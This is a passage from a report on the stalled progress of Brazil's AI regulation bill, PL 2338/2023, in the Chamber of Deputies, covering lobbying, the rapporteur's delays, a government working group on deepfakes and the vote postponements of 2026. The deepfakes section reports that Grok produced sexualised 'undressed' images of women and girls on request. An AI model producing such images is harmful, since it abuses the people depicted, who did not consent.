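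Lippi's answer is plausible because lobbyists often visit politicians who already agree with them, which makes records of visits hard to interpret. Some of the 83 visits may also have concerned other legislation, such as the bill on children's safety or tax breaks for data centres. The records do establish that the lobbyists had access. A civil society representative, whose name Aos Fatos withheld, complained to the outlet that her side could afford one visit while the companies came every week. Yasmin Curzi, the law professor, made the same point to CIVICUS, saying that most Brazilian civil society groups are based outside Brasília and that repeated trips there are expensive.

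Canziani, Ribeiro and Ventura also went to the United States in September 2025, where they met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ventura listed visits to companies including Anthropic, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI. Canziani said that the Free Market Parliamentary Front, a group of legislators, covered the travel costs, but Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Ribeiro visited Google, Meta and Microsoft at public expense. The two accounts may describe different travellers' costs or different trips.

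Ribeiro had said that he would bring the bill to a vote before the end of 2025, but by December he had not published his report. On 10 December, a year to the day after the Senate's vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede published an open letter asking deputies to make his text available and allow time for analysis. The coalition wanted to see what he had changed in the Senate's version, and the timing of its letter suggests that it feared another rushed vote. The committee finished the year without voting, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025), which warned that Brazil would enter the 2026 elections without settled rules on AI.

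### Deepfakes

One gap in the Senate's text became more obvious during the delay. A working group set up by the president's communications secretariat in May 2025 concluded that the text covered generative AI but had no specific provisions on deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video). The government took proposals on deepfakes to the special committee that September, according to Câmara dos Deputados. Around the new year, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "undress" women and girls in photographs, and it produced the images.

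The Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes* recommended a legal definition, additional rights for affected persons and a new category of excessive risk. It also proposed requiring systems that generate sexual or nude deepfakes to identify the user who requested the image and give that user a way to indicate that the woman depicted had consented. Identification would help victims find someone to hold responsible. The consent rule looks weak, because someone making an abusive image could lie.

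This part of the bill is the closest to the work of WITNESS, Martins dos Santos's current employer, which has long worked on deepfakes. The working group's list of members includes Barbosa and Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists, but not Martins dos Santos. No submission to the Chamber from her or WITNESS on any part of the bill has been found.

### The postponements of 2026

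Canziani expected the Chamber to consider the bill in the first half of 2026. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote on 9 June, saying that the text was still being drafted and could not advance without talks with the Senate first. Such talks make sense, because the Senate has the last word on the Chamber's amendments and could restore its own version. But the need for talks does not explain why Ribeiro was still writing his report more than a year after the committee began work.

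By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as left in a regulatory vacuum, apart from strict electoral court rules that they had to follow immediately. Delay therefore creates problems for business too, although a company that expects a demanding law may prefer to wait.

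On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No report of a vote has appeared since.

*Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reports that in early December the Chamber approved a bill on competition in digital markets, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products, and sent it to the Senate. Headlines about the regulation of "big techs" refer to that bill, not to PL 2338/2023. Prado names Ribeiro, who is preparing the report on the AI bill, as one of the deputies reportedly working behind the scenes to weaken the competition bill. Prado also quotes Humberto Ribeiro of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, who accuses the deputy of hollowing out the AI bill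 as well. Nobody can properly test that accusation until the deputy publishes his report.

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. If deputies do not vote by then, the bill will carry over to the new Chamber, because the Chamber's rules preserve bills that came from the Senate. Special committees end with the legislature, so the bill will probably need a new committee and rapporteur unless the new Chamber takes it straight to the floor.
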